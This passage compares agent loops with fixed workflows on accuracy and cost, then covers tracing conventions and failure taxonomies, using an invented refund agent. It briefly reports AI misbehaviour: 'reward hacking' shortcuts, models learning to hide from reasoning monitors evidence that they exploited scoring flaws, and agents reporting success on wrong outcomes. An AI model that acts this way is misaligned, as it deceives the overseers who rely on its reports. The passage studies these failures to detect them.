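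With a separate node for each tool, and the reviewing model treated as a tool, the refund agent's loop looks like this:

```
start --> model --> end
            |
            +<--> find_order
            +<--> read_policy
            +<--> request_review
            +<--> issue_refund
```

The model node has an edge to and from each tool. With n tools, the graph has 2n + 2 edges, or 10 here, two fewer than the workflow, but the number of paths is unlimited. If the model makes one tool call at a time, there are n^k possible sequences of k calls. Four tools and five calls give 4^5 = 1,024 sequences, while the refund workflow has four paths in total.

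In some of these sequences, the agent pays before looking up the order, and in one it pays five times. The graph permits them all, so checking its structure could not rule them out. Any protection has to come from the prompt, the tools or the harness.

CloudWeGo, the open-source project behind the agent framework Eino, argues in *Agent or Graph?* that such a graph only simulates an agent, and compares this to writing code in Word. It objects that graphs deliver a final result, while users of an agent often want to follow the intermediate steps. It also objects that the branch after the model call must first check whether the output contains a tool call, which can delay text that the user could already be reading. CloudWeGo therefore advises against using agents as nodes and prefers to give an agent whole graphs as tools.

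These objections seem to apply to particular runtimes more than to graphs in general. LangGraph can stream the model's text and the state while a graph runs, and Google's ADK allows agents as nodes. CloudWeGo's objection about purpose is stronger, since a graph adds checkpoints and pauses to an agent loop but hardly restricts what the agent can do.

### Graphs that a model writes

A model can also generate the structure itself, most simply as a plan. In the plan-execute-replan pattern described by CloudWeGo, a planner lists the steps before any of them runs, an executor carries them out, and a replanner revises the remaining steps based on the results. The edges between these three components stay the same for every request, but the plan is stored as data in the state and can differ each time.

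The shop could inspect such a plan before the first tool call. But the planner has no results to work from, so it can't determine whether a refund will exceed $100. It must either include a condition in the plan or leave the replanner to add the review.

Another approach is to search for a good workflow once and then use it for many requests. *OOPMAS* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems from 2024, ADAS and AFlow. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), a model repeatedly writes new agent designs as code and stores them in an archive. AFlow assembles workflows from a fixed set of operators using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries variations and devotes more of its trials to those that have scored well.

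ADAS and AFlow each produced one workflow per benchmark. Cheng and colleagues object that easy and hard questions need different workflows, and that real services receive a mixture of tasks. Their own system, OOPMAS, builds a workflow for every query:

1. In a single call, a model writes a pool of agents for the whole batch of queries. Each agent is a Python class with a role prompt, tools and stored state.
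2. For each query, the system checks whether the pool lacks some expertise and adds agents if necessary.
3. The model writes a Python program that calls these agents. A simple check rejects programs that have invalid syntax, no entry point or no call to an agent.
4. The system runs the program and scores its answer. After a crash or a wrong answer, the model diagnoses the cause and writes a corrected program.
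5. The lessons from each round go into a "skill library", which the model receives as part of its input in later rounds.

The main test contained 120 questions on coding, mathematics and question answering. With GPT-5, OOPMAS scored 89.6%, ADAS 71.5% and AFlow 30.0%. AFlow's final workflow was designed for code, and it scored 90% on coding and zero on mathematics and question answering. On 180 harder questions, OOPMAS scored 90.8% and ADAS 72.3%.

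Cheng and colleagues repeated the first test with other models. With GPT-5-nano, a small model, AFlow scored 65.4% and OOPMAS 51.0%. With GPT-5.2, OOPMAS reached 92.4% and led by about 27 points, which puts AFlow at around 65%. AFlow scored about the same with the weakest and the strongest model, while OOPMAS gained 41 points. Cheng and colleagues explain that a weak model writes unreliable agent code, whereas AFlow needs no new code once its search is over. AFlow's score with GPT-5-nano is also more than twice its score with GPT-5 in the main test, so its results may depend heavily on which workflow a particular search finds.

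The size of OOPMAS's lead is hard to interpret. Its repair step uses the score for the question it is answering, so the system gets several graded attempts. A real service would have no such score. The headline figure also comes from the better of two configurations. The comparison does not include GPT-5 answering each question in one call, although most queries in the main test needed only one agent call. Removing the skill library or other parts of the optimisation changed the score by no more than 3.5 points. Elaborate workflows may therefore account for only part of the gain.

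The extra accuracy was also expensive. OOPMAS cost $35 on the main test, or about $0.29 per question, compared with an estimated $15 for ADAS. Cheng and colleagues call this a premium of about seven times, but the two amounts differ by a factor of 2.3. On the harder questions, OOPMAS cost $271, nearly 11 times the estimated $25 for ADAS. In one typical run on the main test, 58% of the cost went into writing workflows and 36% into running them. ADAS and AFlow can reuse a workflow for further queries without a new search, but OOPMAS writes a new program for each query.

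If the shop generated its refund workflows in this way, it would also need a stricter check before running them. The OOPMAS check would accept a program that called `issue_refund` for $140 without review, as long as the program was valid Python and called at least one agent.

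## How loops and workflows compare in accuracy and cost

Measuring the effect of a fixed order of calls requires running a workflow and an agent loop with the same model, tools and tasks. Few published comparisons do this, and their results conflict. Workflows have usually been cheaper. Either design can be more accurate, and much of the difference seems to come from the tools, the prompts and the quality of the particular workflow.

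### Comparisons with shared tools

Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, spent about six weeks building workflows by hand for 19 tasks, from logic puzzles to income tax and customer service. They tuned each workflow on validation data. The workflows' tools were either ordinary code or "pseudo-tools", functions that call a model with only part of the context. They then gave the same tools to a ReAct loop, and used DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model throughout.

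| Design | Average score | Cost per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built workflow | 0.64 | $0.70 |
| ReAct loop, same tools | 0.56 | $1.66 |
| New script for each task, same tools | 0.49 | $0.90 |
| Tuned prompt, no tools | 0.56 | $0.46 |
| Default prompt, no tools | 0.47 | $0.44 |

In the third row, the model wrote a complete script of tool calls for each task before any of them ran.

The workflows cost less than the loop on all 19 tasks and scored higher on 12. Two tasks account for about half of the gap in accuracy. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the workflow scored 0.75 and the loop 0.32. On the US income tax task, the workflow scored 0.50 and the loop 0.15. Without these two tasks, the workflows would average 0.64 and the loop 0.60.

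The loop scored higher on the other seven: four sets of puzzles, a set of medical formulas, maths problems about tables, and the retail part of τ-bench. The retail test is the closest to the invented refund agent, since the model handles customers' orders over several messages. The loop completed about 30 of the 54 test conversations and the workflow about 28, a difference too small to favour either. The loop cost $7.03 per 100 conversations and the workflow $4.75. On two of the puzzle sets, the default prompt with no tools beat both designs by about 20 points.

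The workflows had one advantage in this comparison. Kumar and colleagues tuned them by hand, while the loop ran on a default prompt generated from the task's description. Tuning the prompt for the version without tools raised its average from 0.47 to 0.56, a gain slightly larger than the workflows' lead over the loop. Much of that gain came from instructions to follow a certain procedure, and without them the tuned prompts averaged 0.50. So a prompt can supply some of what a workflow supplies. The loop's tool calls often failed because of syntax errors or unsuitable content. Tuning might have reduced these failures, although Kumar and colleagues warn that tuning a loop is slow and expensive.

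Changing the tools made about as much difference as changing the structure. For eight of the tasks, a model derived new pseudo-tools from the records of earlier runs. With these, the loop's average accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.54, close to the hand-built workflows' 0.55, and its cost rose from $1.15 to $11.17 per 100 tasks.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, separated structure from tools more carefully. Their 52 tasks came from nanophotonics, the design of tiny structures that control light. They compared three designs:

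- **Workflow.** In a fixed LangGraph graph, one model call proposes a device and a simulator tests it. The model then receives the results and tries again, for up to five rounds.
- **Loop with the same simulator.** The model chooses its own steps and can use a shell and files, but it must run simulations through the workflow's interface.
- **Coding loop.** The model can also write its own simulation code.

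The success rates below are averages over three groups of tasks.

| Model | Workflow (%) | Loop, same simulator (%) | Coding loop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 11.6 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.5 | 37.0 | 33.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0 | 49.8 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 65.4 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.1 | 68.9 | 79.8 |

When both used the same simulator interface, the loop performed much worse than the workflow with the two older Gemini models and about as well with the two strongest models. A loop had a large lead only when it used Sonnet 4.6 and was free to write code, so that comparison differed in tools as well as structure.

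The workflow also used the fewest tokens with every model. With Sonnet 4.6, it used 314,000 per task, compared with 1.5 million for the loop and 1.37 million for the coding loop. Code, interface or file errors caused 50 of the coding loop's 115 failures across all models, while the workflow had no failures of this kind.

The numbers are less certain because Zhang and colleagues ran each case once and had the model that designed a device also write the script that scored it. A model that writes lenient scripts would therefore get a better score.

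### Stronger models

One explanation for the disagreement is that weak models need a fixed structure and strong models do better without it. The most striking evidence is in *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026). Zhou, Zhao and colleagues tested models on 100 episodes of R2R-CE, in which an agent must follow written directions through a simulated building. In the basic loop, the model could request a camera image, move forward, turn or stop.

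The comparison included two published workflows, SmartWay and O2C-Nav. In both, code determines when to call the model and how to use its output, and a waypoint module proposes where to walk next. Zhou and colleagues also tested a loop that could move only to waypoints from SmartWay's predictor. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached its goal.

| Model | Basic loop | SmartWay | O2C-Nav | Loop with waypoints |
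|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.3 | 38 | 41 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0 | 49 | 54 | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 | 56.7 | 45 | 58 | 73 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.7 | 52 | 61 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.7 | 59 | 72 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3 | 65 | 69 | 83.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 62 | 62 | 81 |

Both workflows did slightly better than the basic loop with GPT-5.5, but 13 to 21 points worse with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the loops made better use of the stronger models.

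However, the workflows had waypoints and the basic loop did not. Adding them to the loop raised its success rate with GPT-5.5 from 46 to 67, well above both workflows. For the four models with figures in every column, the loop with waypoints beat the better workflow by 13 to 19 points, and this lead did not clearly grow with model strength. The apparent switch from workflows to loops therefore seems to come mostly from the waypoint tool, which helped weaker models more.

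The loop's remaining lead could have causes other than the order of steps. Zhou and colleagues note that they cannot isolate the effect of structure because serving and context handling also differed.

Stronger models did better when waypoints were optional. When they could move only by waypoints, Claude Fable 5 reached 69% and Claude Opus 5 reached 70%, about the same as with basic moves alone. When they could choose between waypoints and basic moves, they reached 77% and 78%. Opus 5.5 reached 85.7% with the choice and 83.7% without it. Claude Haiku 5.5, a weaker model, did better without the choice, at 59% compared with 51%. Two small Qwen models rose from 5% and 7% with basic moves to 43% and 44% with compulsory waypoints. Most of these figures come from one run of 100 episodes, so a gap of two points is only two episodes, but the larger gaps suggest that restricting a model's options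 helps weak models most.

The OOPMAS results fit this pattern, since Cheng and colleagues found the fixed workflow ahead only with the weakest model.

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require searching and reading files. It compared a single agent loop with six multi-agent workflows, and the added structure helped only the stronger model. With GPT-4.1, a workflow called Jarvis answered 46.7% of the questions correctly and the loop 37.6%. With Qwen3-32B, the weaker model on this test, Jarvis answered 26.1% correctly and the loop 30.9%, and the other five workflows also scored below the loop. These were single runs too, but they suggest that model strength alone doesn't decide which design is better.

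### Predictable tasks

Anthropic's advice to use workflows for well-defined tasks suggests another explanation, and fairly good evidence supports this half of the advice. For *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) recorded successful runs of an agent in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A second agent then turned the traces into workflow graphs. The runs covered three kinds of request: follow musicians of a certain genre, shift an alarm and disable the rest, and remove songs from before or after a given year.

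The workflows succeeded on all 30 new cases and the original agent on 29. The median workflow run cost 98 times less and took 0.6 seconds instead of 46. Most of the saving came from replacing model calls with code. The song workflow made no model calls, and the others made one or two per run, each to choose from a fixed list of options. García-Carrasco and colleagues also gave these choices to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model behind the original agent, instead of a small decision model. The cost rose sevenfold but was still a twentieth of the agent's.

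The new cases had different users and data, but every instruction had already appeared in the traces. The result therefore applies to tasks where both the steps and the requests are predictable. When the second agent had only one trace, its alarm workflow solved four of ten cases and its song workflow solved two of ten, because the agent had treated details of that one request as fixed. With three traces, both workflows solved all ten.

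The health-care study *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026) found a smaller difference in accuracy. It compared an autonomous agent with robotic process automation (software that repeats a fixed series of actions) on the same web portal. The fixed automation classified 98.90% of exams correctly and the agent 96.49%. The two were equally reliable at completing the process and differed mainly in cost and time. The agent's accuracy also changed by 3.51 percentage points between two rounds with the same patients, substantially more than the fixed automation's.

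Some tasks are so predictable that they need no model. Kumar and colleagues tried two methods of generating workflows automatically, and the best result averaged 0.76 on eight tasks, compared with 0.55 for the hand-built workflows. On three of the tasks, however, both methods produced Python programs that used no model. These programs, some of them hundreds of steps long, bypassed the tools and found answers by text matching and search.

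Kumar and colleagues discuss this as "reward hacking", although most of the programs also worked on new examples. A program that solves the task cheaply may be what a user wants, but it is no longer the workflow that the designer meant to improve. On three other tasks, where they saw no shortcuts, the same method raised the average only from 0.62 to 0.68. Even this probably overstates the gain, because they reported whichever version did best on the evaluation set.

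The invented shop could use a similar shortcut on purpose. If its records list the returned items, ordinary code can add up their prices, so the model could not have written $140.

The other half of the advice, that open-ended problems suit loops, has weaker support. HALO included 11 open-ended tasks with loosened requirements. The workflow still beat a loop that had the same simulator for four of the five models, and Sonnet 4.6 was the exception. Each task changes a score by about nine percentage points, so the evidence is limited. The workflow may also have done well because it could revise a design after each simulation, which can be enough when a task needs several attempts but not a free choice of steps.

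### The particular workflow

Results for one workflow may not apply to another. In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks, three times with each design. The designs included six workflows, in which code outside the basic agent loop controlled how often the loop was called and how its answers were combined.

| Design | Correct (%) | Tokens per task |
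|---|---|---|
| Single agent loop | 76.7 | 23,700 |
| EvoAgent | 79.7 | 30,000 |
| ChatEval | 74.9 | 103,000 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7 | 33,000 |
| Jarvis | 69.3 | 8,700 |
| CAMEL | 68.6 | 7,700 |
| AutoGen | 67.9 | 11,600 |

With the same model and available tools, the best and worst workflows were 12 points apart, a wider gap than the one between workflows and loops in Kumar and colleagues' averages. Only EvoAgent, which evolves its agents' prompts, beat the single loop, and nearly two-thirds of its extra correct answers came from one benchmark of reasoning puzzles. Jarvis, the best of the six on GAIA with GPT-4.1, was 7 points behind the single loop here.

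ChatEval had the most uneven results. It scored 85.3% on a test of following instructions, where the single loop scored 63.1%, but only 4.4% on competition mathematics, where the loop scored 48.9%. The low maths score may be partly due to its agents talking each other out of correct answers. Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the final one on 371 school maths problems and found that the discussion had turned 36 correct answers into wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers into correct ones. An extra reviewer in the refund workflow could similarly reject a correct $60 refund.

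Fu and colleagues rebuilt these published designs on a common platform, so the originals might do better in their own software. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may be less easily persuaded.

A loop normally keeps its conversation history, so it might also beat a workflow of separate calls for that reason alone, rather than because of its structure. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tested the effect of history by running the same workflows in two ways with Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, once with each step as a separate call without the earlier conversation and once with a single agent carrying out all the steps in one conversation. For a workflow found by AFlow, the share of programming problems solved rose from 86.8% with separate calls to 90.5% in the single conversation. For another workflow, it barely changed, from 87.0% to 87.4%.

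Results also vary with the harness. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the vendors' harnesses with a much simpler one, twelve models' results changed by −8 to +8 points, with no consistent direction.

Fu and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 in Claude Code, where it created its own team of agents for each GAIA task. This setup answered 66.7% of tasks correctly with about 53,000 tokens per task, while their single loop answered 37.6% with about 460,000. The two systems had different runtimes and execution limits, so we can't tell from this experiment which feature helped. Still, the gap is much larger than any they found between workflows and the single loop on GAIA.

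### When a workflow saves money

A loop pays repeatedly for its growing history, which gives a workflow an advantage in cost per run. But someone also has to build the workflow. If it costs F more to build than a loop, and each run costs w with the workflow and l with the loop, the workflow becomes cheaper overall after

F / (l − w) runs.

For the AppWorld workflows, F was the cost of recording the traces and generating the graph, 6 to 13 cents for each kind of request. The workflows had saved that much after 31 to 50 runs.

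A workflow built by hand takes much longer to pay off. On the retail test, Kumar and colleagues' workflow saved $2.28 per 100 conversations. If building such a workflow took an extra $5,000 of developer time, a shop would need about 219,000 conversations to recover that from lower model costs. A small shop would need another reason to build one, such as accuracy or control.

Workflows with many agents can also cost more per task than simpler designs. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) had agents translate a particle-physics program from Fortran to C++. In the multi-agent workflow, several agents translated files in parallel and another combined and tested the results. In the simpler design, which they call a loop, one agent translated and a second reviewed, for up to five cycles. With Claude Opus 5 in Claude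 Code, both designs completed the same 15 files in 69 minutes. The loop cost $17.76, about 40% of the multi-agent workflow's $43.68.

Dhruv and colleagues explain that the files were small compared with the background material needed to translate them, and each parallel agent had to read that material separately. They expect parallel agents to be worthwhile only when both the work and its context are independent.

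The 40% figure comes from one run of each design, and both runs avoided a directory of difficult files because of notes from an earlier run. When Dhruv and colleagues reran the loop without those notes, it cost $1.88 per file, or 65% of the multi-agent workflow's $2.91.

The cheaper design was itself a simple workflow, in which code made the author and reviewer take turns and each step ran an agent loop. The experiment therefore doesn't cleanly compare a loop with a workflow either. It mainly shows the cost of using many agents on this task.

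In a further comparison, the author-reviewer design cost less when code enforced its limits. Claude Code received the limits only in the prompt, and in one phase the author ran for 67 iterations although the limit was 30. CodeScribe, the team's own harness, enforced the limits and never exceeded them. With Opus 5, CodeScribe cost $0.95 to $1.07 per file, and Claude Code cost $1.18 to $1.88. The two harnesses also differed in their tools and use of caching, so the limits may explain only part of the saving.

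### What companies deploy

Companies seem to have preferred workflows, at least in 2025. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and found structured workflows in 16 cases. In one of them, an insurance agent always checked coverage, then medical necessity, then risks, but had some freedom within each step. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in a sandbox with automated tests.

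A separate survey of deployed systems found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. In the interviews, teams explained that they wanted control, reliability and a chance for experts to step in. Some limited the number of steps because planning was unpredictable or users would have to wait too long.

Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025. They started with teams in their own professional network, and most of the 20 teams were in the Americas. They advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each design is. The models the teams named were the leading ones at the time, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Companies choosing a design now can use much stronger models, including those that did best in Zhou and colleagues' loops.

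The teams' preference for workflows is also weak evidence about accuracy. Three-quarters of the teams had no benchmark for their agent and relied on methods such as user feedback and A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users. Most of these teams probably never measured whether a loop would have made fewer mistakes.

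## What runtime logs record and which failures they show

A developer has to read a run's trace to find out why that run failed, because success rates only describe many runs together.

### Spans

Many tracing tools store a run as a set of spans. A span records one operation, with a name, a start time, an end time and named values called attributes. Each span has its own ID and, unless it is the outermost one, the ID of its parent, the span of the operation that started it. A program can use these IDs to rebuild the run as a tree. The outermost span covers the whole run, so not every span is a step.

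OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for standardising such records, has conventions for systems that use language models. In its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a model call can appear as a `chat` span and a tool execution as an `execute_tool` span. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes `invoke_agent` for an agent's run and, in a newer version, `invoke_workflow` for a workflow.

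The conventions are still changing. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had not made an official release there by August 21. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, `gen_ai.provider.name` has replaced `gen_ai.system`, among other changes. OpenTelemetry asks existing tracing tools to keep the older format unless a developer opts in to the new one. Two tools may therefore log the same thing under different names, and a search for one name would miss some of the records.

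### The refund run as spans

Suppose the invented shop built its refund agent as an agent loop and put the reviewing model behind a tool called `request_review`. The six steps of the failed run would become eleven spans:

```
a1   invoke_agent refund_agent
  a2   chat agent-model                requests find_order
  a3   execute_tool find_order
  a4   chat agent-model                requests read_policy
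  a5   execute_tool read_policy
  a6   chat agent-model                writes $140, requests review
  a7   execute_tool request_review
    a8   chat review-model             approves $140
  a9   chat agent-model                requests issue_refund
  a10  execute_tool issue_refund
  a11  chat agent-model                reports success
```

Here are the main attributes of three of them. An asterisk marks those that a tracing tool records only if the developer opts in.

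```
span a1     parent: none     10:15:02.0 to 10:15:14.5
  gen_ai.operation.name         invoke_agent
  gen_ai.agent.name             refund_agent
  gen_ai.agent.version          1.4.0
  gen_ai.conversation.id        conv_88

span a6     parent: a1       10:15:05.9 to 10:15:08.3
  gen_ai.operation.name         chat
  gen_ai.provider.name          example_provider
  gen_ai.request.model          agent-model
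  gen_ai.response.model         agent-model-2026-11-02
  gen_ai.usage.input_tokens     2310
  gen_ai.usage.output_tokens    96
  gen_ai.input.messages *       the request, the prices, the policy
  gen_ai.output.messages *      "$140 is due", call to request_review

span a10    parent: a1       10:15:11.8 to 10:15:12.2
  gen_ai.operation.name         execute_tool
  gen_ai.tool.name              issue_refund
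  gen_ai.tool.call.id           call_31
  gen_ai.tool.call.arguments *  {"order_id": "1042", "amount": 140}
  gen_ai.tool.call.result *     {"status": "processed"}
```

The nesting shows that the approval came from a model call inside the review tool, and the times show that the review ended before the payment began. No span has the `error.type` attribute, which the conventions require only when an operation ends in an error.

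Without the lines marked with an asterisk, the trace would show that the agent paid a refund after a review, but not whether the amount was $60 or $140.

### What a trace leaves out

OpenTelemetry leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are often large and may contain personal data. Developers can choose to record them on spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for uses such as testing before release. For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive content, it recommends storing the text elsewhere with separate access controls and keeping only a reference on the span. Tracing tools may also let users shorten long messages, so a recorded input can be incomplete.

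Some model providers withhold the full text of a model's reasoning, so the harness cannot record it. Written reasoning can also omit what an agent did. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) notes that models trained against a monitor of their reasoning can learn to hide evidence that they exploited flaws in their scoring.

Runtime logs also omit much of what happens outside the agent. The `find_order` span can contain what the order system returned, but not a change a staff member made there a minute later. To find out how a run turned out, a developer usually has to query the shop's own records.

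A log may not even show which model responded. A program may request a general name such as `agent-model`, which the provider directs to a newer version from time to time. The conventions therefore have separate attributes for the model requested and the model that responded, but the second is recommended rather than required. OpenTelemetry also warns that the recorded provider may differ from the actual one, because several companies offer models through OpenAI's interface.

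### Running a trace again

Developers can often reproduce a bug in ordinary software by running it again with the same input. This is less reliable with agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains that repeated runs may produce different answers, tool calls or reasoning because a model's output is partly random. A failure may therefore come from a real defect, an unlucky sample, the environment or a combination of these. Some providers accept a seed, a number that controls the random choices, but OpenTelemetry says only that requests with the same seed are "more likely" to return the same result.

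One successful re-run is thus poor evidence that a problem has gone away. If an agent fails in a fraction f of runs, independently each time, the probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − f)^n. For f = 0.1 and n = 10, this is 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35. At that failure rate, a developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

The environment may have changed too. After the $140 refund, `find_order` might return the order as fully refunded, and the agent would face a different task. If the shop had kept a copy of the database from before the refund, rerunning the agent on it would avoid this.

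A harness can also replay the log, using the recorded outputs and results instead of making new calls. This repeats the run exactly without making any payments. Replay is useful for finding bugs in the harness, but it cannot show how the model would have responded to a better prompt. If the developer lets the model generate new output from step 3 onwards, the rest of the log may no longer match. For example, if the model now asks to pay $60 and did not do so in the original run, the log has no result to return.

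### MAST

The best-known catalogue of failures found by reading traces is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) derived it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from 150 traces of multi-agent systems. They used grounded theory, which means they formed categories as they read the traces instead of starting with a list. Annotators then labelled small sets of traces independently, discussed their disagreements, revised the definitions and repeated the process.

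Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, for instance, annotators who agree on 94% of labels have a kappa of 0.88. This is high, although each round covered only five traces, and the annotators had settled the definitions together.

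Cemri and colleagues identified 14 failure modes in three categories. They used a language model to label and count these failures in 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks. The model's agreement with human labels had a kappa of 0.77.

| Category | Failure mode | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Step repetition | 15.7 |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4 |
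| | Disobeys task specification | 11.8 |
| | Loss of conversation history | 2.8 |
| | Disobeys role specification | 1.5 |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Mismatch of reasoning and action | 13.2 |
| | Task derailment | 7.4 |
| | Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8 |
| | Conversation reset | 2.2 |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9 |
| | Withholds information | 0.85 |
| Task verification (23.5%) | Incorrect verification | 9.1 |
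| | No or incomplete verification | 8.2 |
| | Premature termination | 6.2 |

These figures are shares of all the failures found, not of runs, and one run can contain several failures. They also depend on the sample. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an earlier version of the study that gave 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% for the three categories. Each mode accounts for less than a sixth of the failures, so fixing any one would leave most of them.

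Cemri and colleagues tested whether the taxonomy could guide repairs to systems including ChatDev, whose agents play roles in a software company. In one version of ChatDev, they rewrote the prompts for these roles. In another, they changed the order of work so that development could return to earlier stages until a senior agent confirmed that every review was complete. Of 32 programs, the original got 8 right, the version with new prompts 11, and the version with the new order 13. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, the score rose from 89.6% to 90.3% with the new prompts and to 91.5% with the new order.

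The other system solved maths problems with the AG2 framework. With GPT-4, a prompt that added a verification step raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, but splitting the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier raised it only to 85.5%. The repairs generally helped, but not by much. ChatDev's gain of five correct programs out of 32 could be partly luck, and its best version still failed on 19. Each repair also changed several things at once, so the results do not show which failure mode mattered.

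*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) suggests how well MAST applies to newer agents. It compared failed and successful traces from three models and found that incorrect verification was the failure mode that separated them most clearly. This mode appeared in 66% of failed traces and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. A faulty check is thus a strong warning sign, but it doesn't prove that a run failed.

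The list of failures fits less well when the agents do not share a process. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined agents that each keep a private context. Step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset had no counterpart there. Other failures were missing from the list, such as an agent never discovering that another could do the job.

### TRAIL

MAST labels show which kinds of failure a trace contains. *TRAIL* (Trace Reasoning and Agentic Issue Localization; Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) also marks where each error occurred. Its dataset contains 148 traces in OpenTelemetry's format from two agents, one that searched the web and one that fixed software bugs. Four annotators with software engineering experience found 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per trace. At least one error appeared in 575 of the 1,987 spans.

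The taxonomy has three areas:

- **Reasoning.** The model invents facts, misreads a tool's output, chooses the wrong tool, ignores an instruction or produces the wrong format.
- **System execution.** A tool has a wrong definition, a key is missing, a service refuses requests or a program runs out of time or memory.
- **Planning and coordination.** The agent loses track of earlier information, repeats calls needlessly, drifts from its goal or organises subtasks badly.

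Many of these errors would not stop a program. In one trace, the agent meant to print the first 20 entries of a directory listing, but the listing was a single string, so the code printed its first 20 characters. In another, the model wrote that it would call a search agent, but then generated code that only printed the task description. Both programs ran normally. The researchers partly caused some errors by adding constraints, such as output length limits, to the bug-fixing agent's prompt to provoke more mistakes.

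Deshpande and colleagues then asked language models to find the errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on joint accuracy, which requires identifying both the right span and the right category. That model is now well over a year old, and later systems have done better. In October 2026, Sanayei and colleagues reported that their verifier, Sauron, beat TRAIL's own judge and another strong verifier on all three of the benchmark's measures.

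Scores from different papers may not be comparable, though. Sanayei and colleagues define joint accuracy as the fraction of annotated errors that a system recovers. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the fraction of a system's predictions that match an annotation. If a trace has 20 annotated errors and a system reports 10 errors, 5 of which match an annotation, the system scores 25% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

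### Silent failure

A silent failure is a run that raises no error and ends with a report of success, even though the outcome is wrong. Huo and colleagues contrast this with traditional programs, which can stop with an exception at the point of failure. In an agent, the first visible sign of an error may appear many steps later, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' coding agents.

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces an example of how such an error spreads. Several agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table that correctly ranked *Demon Slayer* tenth. At step 16, another agent left that film out of its comparison and included *Wonder Woman 1984*, the next film down. The tool had worked properly, but the count at step 19 relied on the agent's list from step 16 and came to five instead of the correct six.

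In an example from Sanayei and colleagues, a user asked an assistant to track February's spending and update a savings report. The assistant replied that it had done so. The updated report gave the total spent at Amazon as $1,147, but the account data the assistant had retrieved gave $1,832.48. Someone reading only the reply or the report would miss the mistake, but could find it by comparing the report with the trace.

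Their main experiment suggests how much such comparisons matter. It used 100 runs of a personal assistant and 2,586 requirements, each of which humans had marked as met or unmet. The score was F1, the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of a verifier's alarms that are correct and the share of unmet requirements that it finds. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, the results were:

| Verifier | Can inspect | F1, all requirements | F1, process requirements |
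|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Agent's response | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Archipelago | Final state | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trace | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Sauron | Final state and trace | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Process requirements concern what the agent did while working, such as consulting an account before reporting its balance. Sauron's lead was largest on these requirements, probably because many actions leave no record in the final state. But Agent-as-a-Judge, which could also inspect the trace, had the lowest overall score. Sauron checks each claim against the original record before using it as evidence, and this may matter as much as its access to the trace. It costs about $3 per run, which would be too expensive for a shop to spend on every small refund.

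The refund run is a slightly different kind of silent failure. Its final message is true because the payment did go through, so comparing the message with the payment record would reveal no error. Finding the mistake requires comparing the amount with the item returned, its price and the policy. A verifier such as Sauron could do this, but only if someone had listed the correct amount among the requirements.

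Huo and colleagues observe that developers rarely write such comparisons as automated tests, even when they inspect traces during debugging, because tracing platforms are poorly integrated with common testing tools.

### Causes and symptoms

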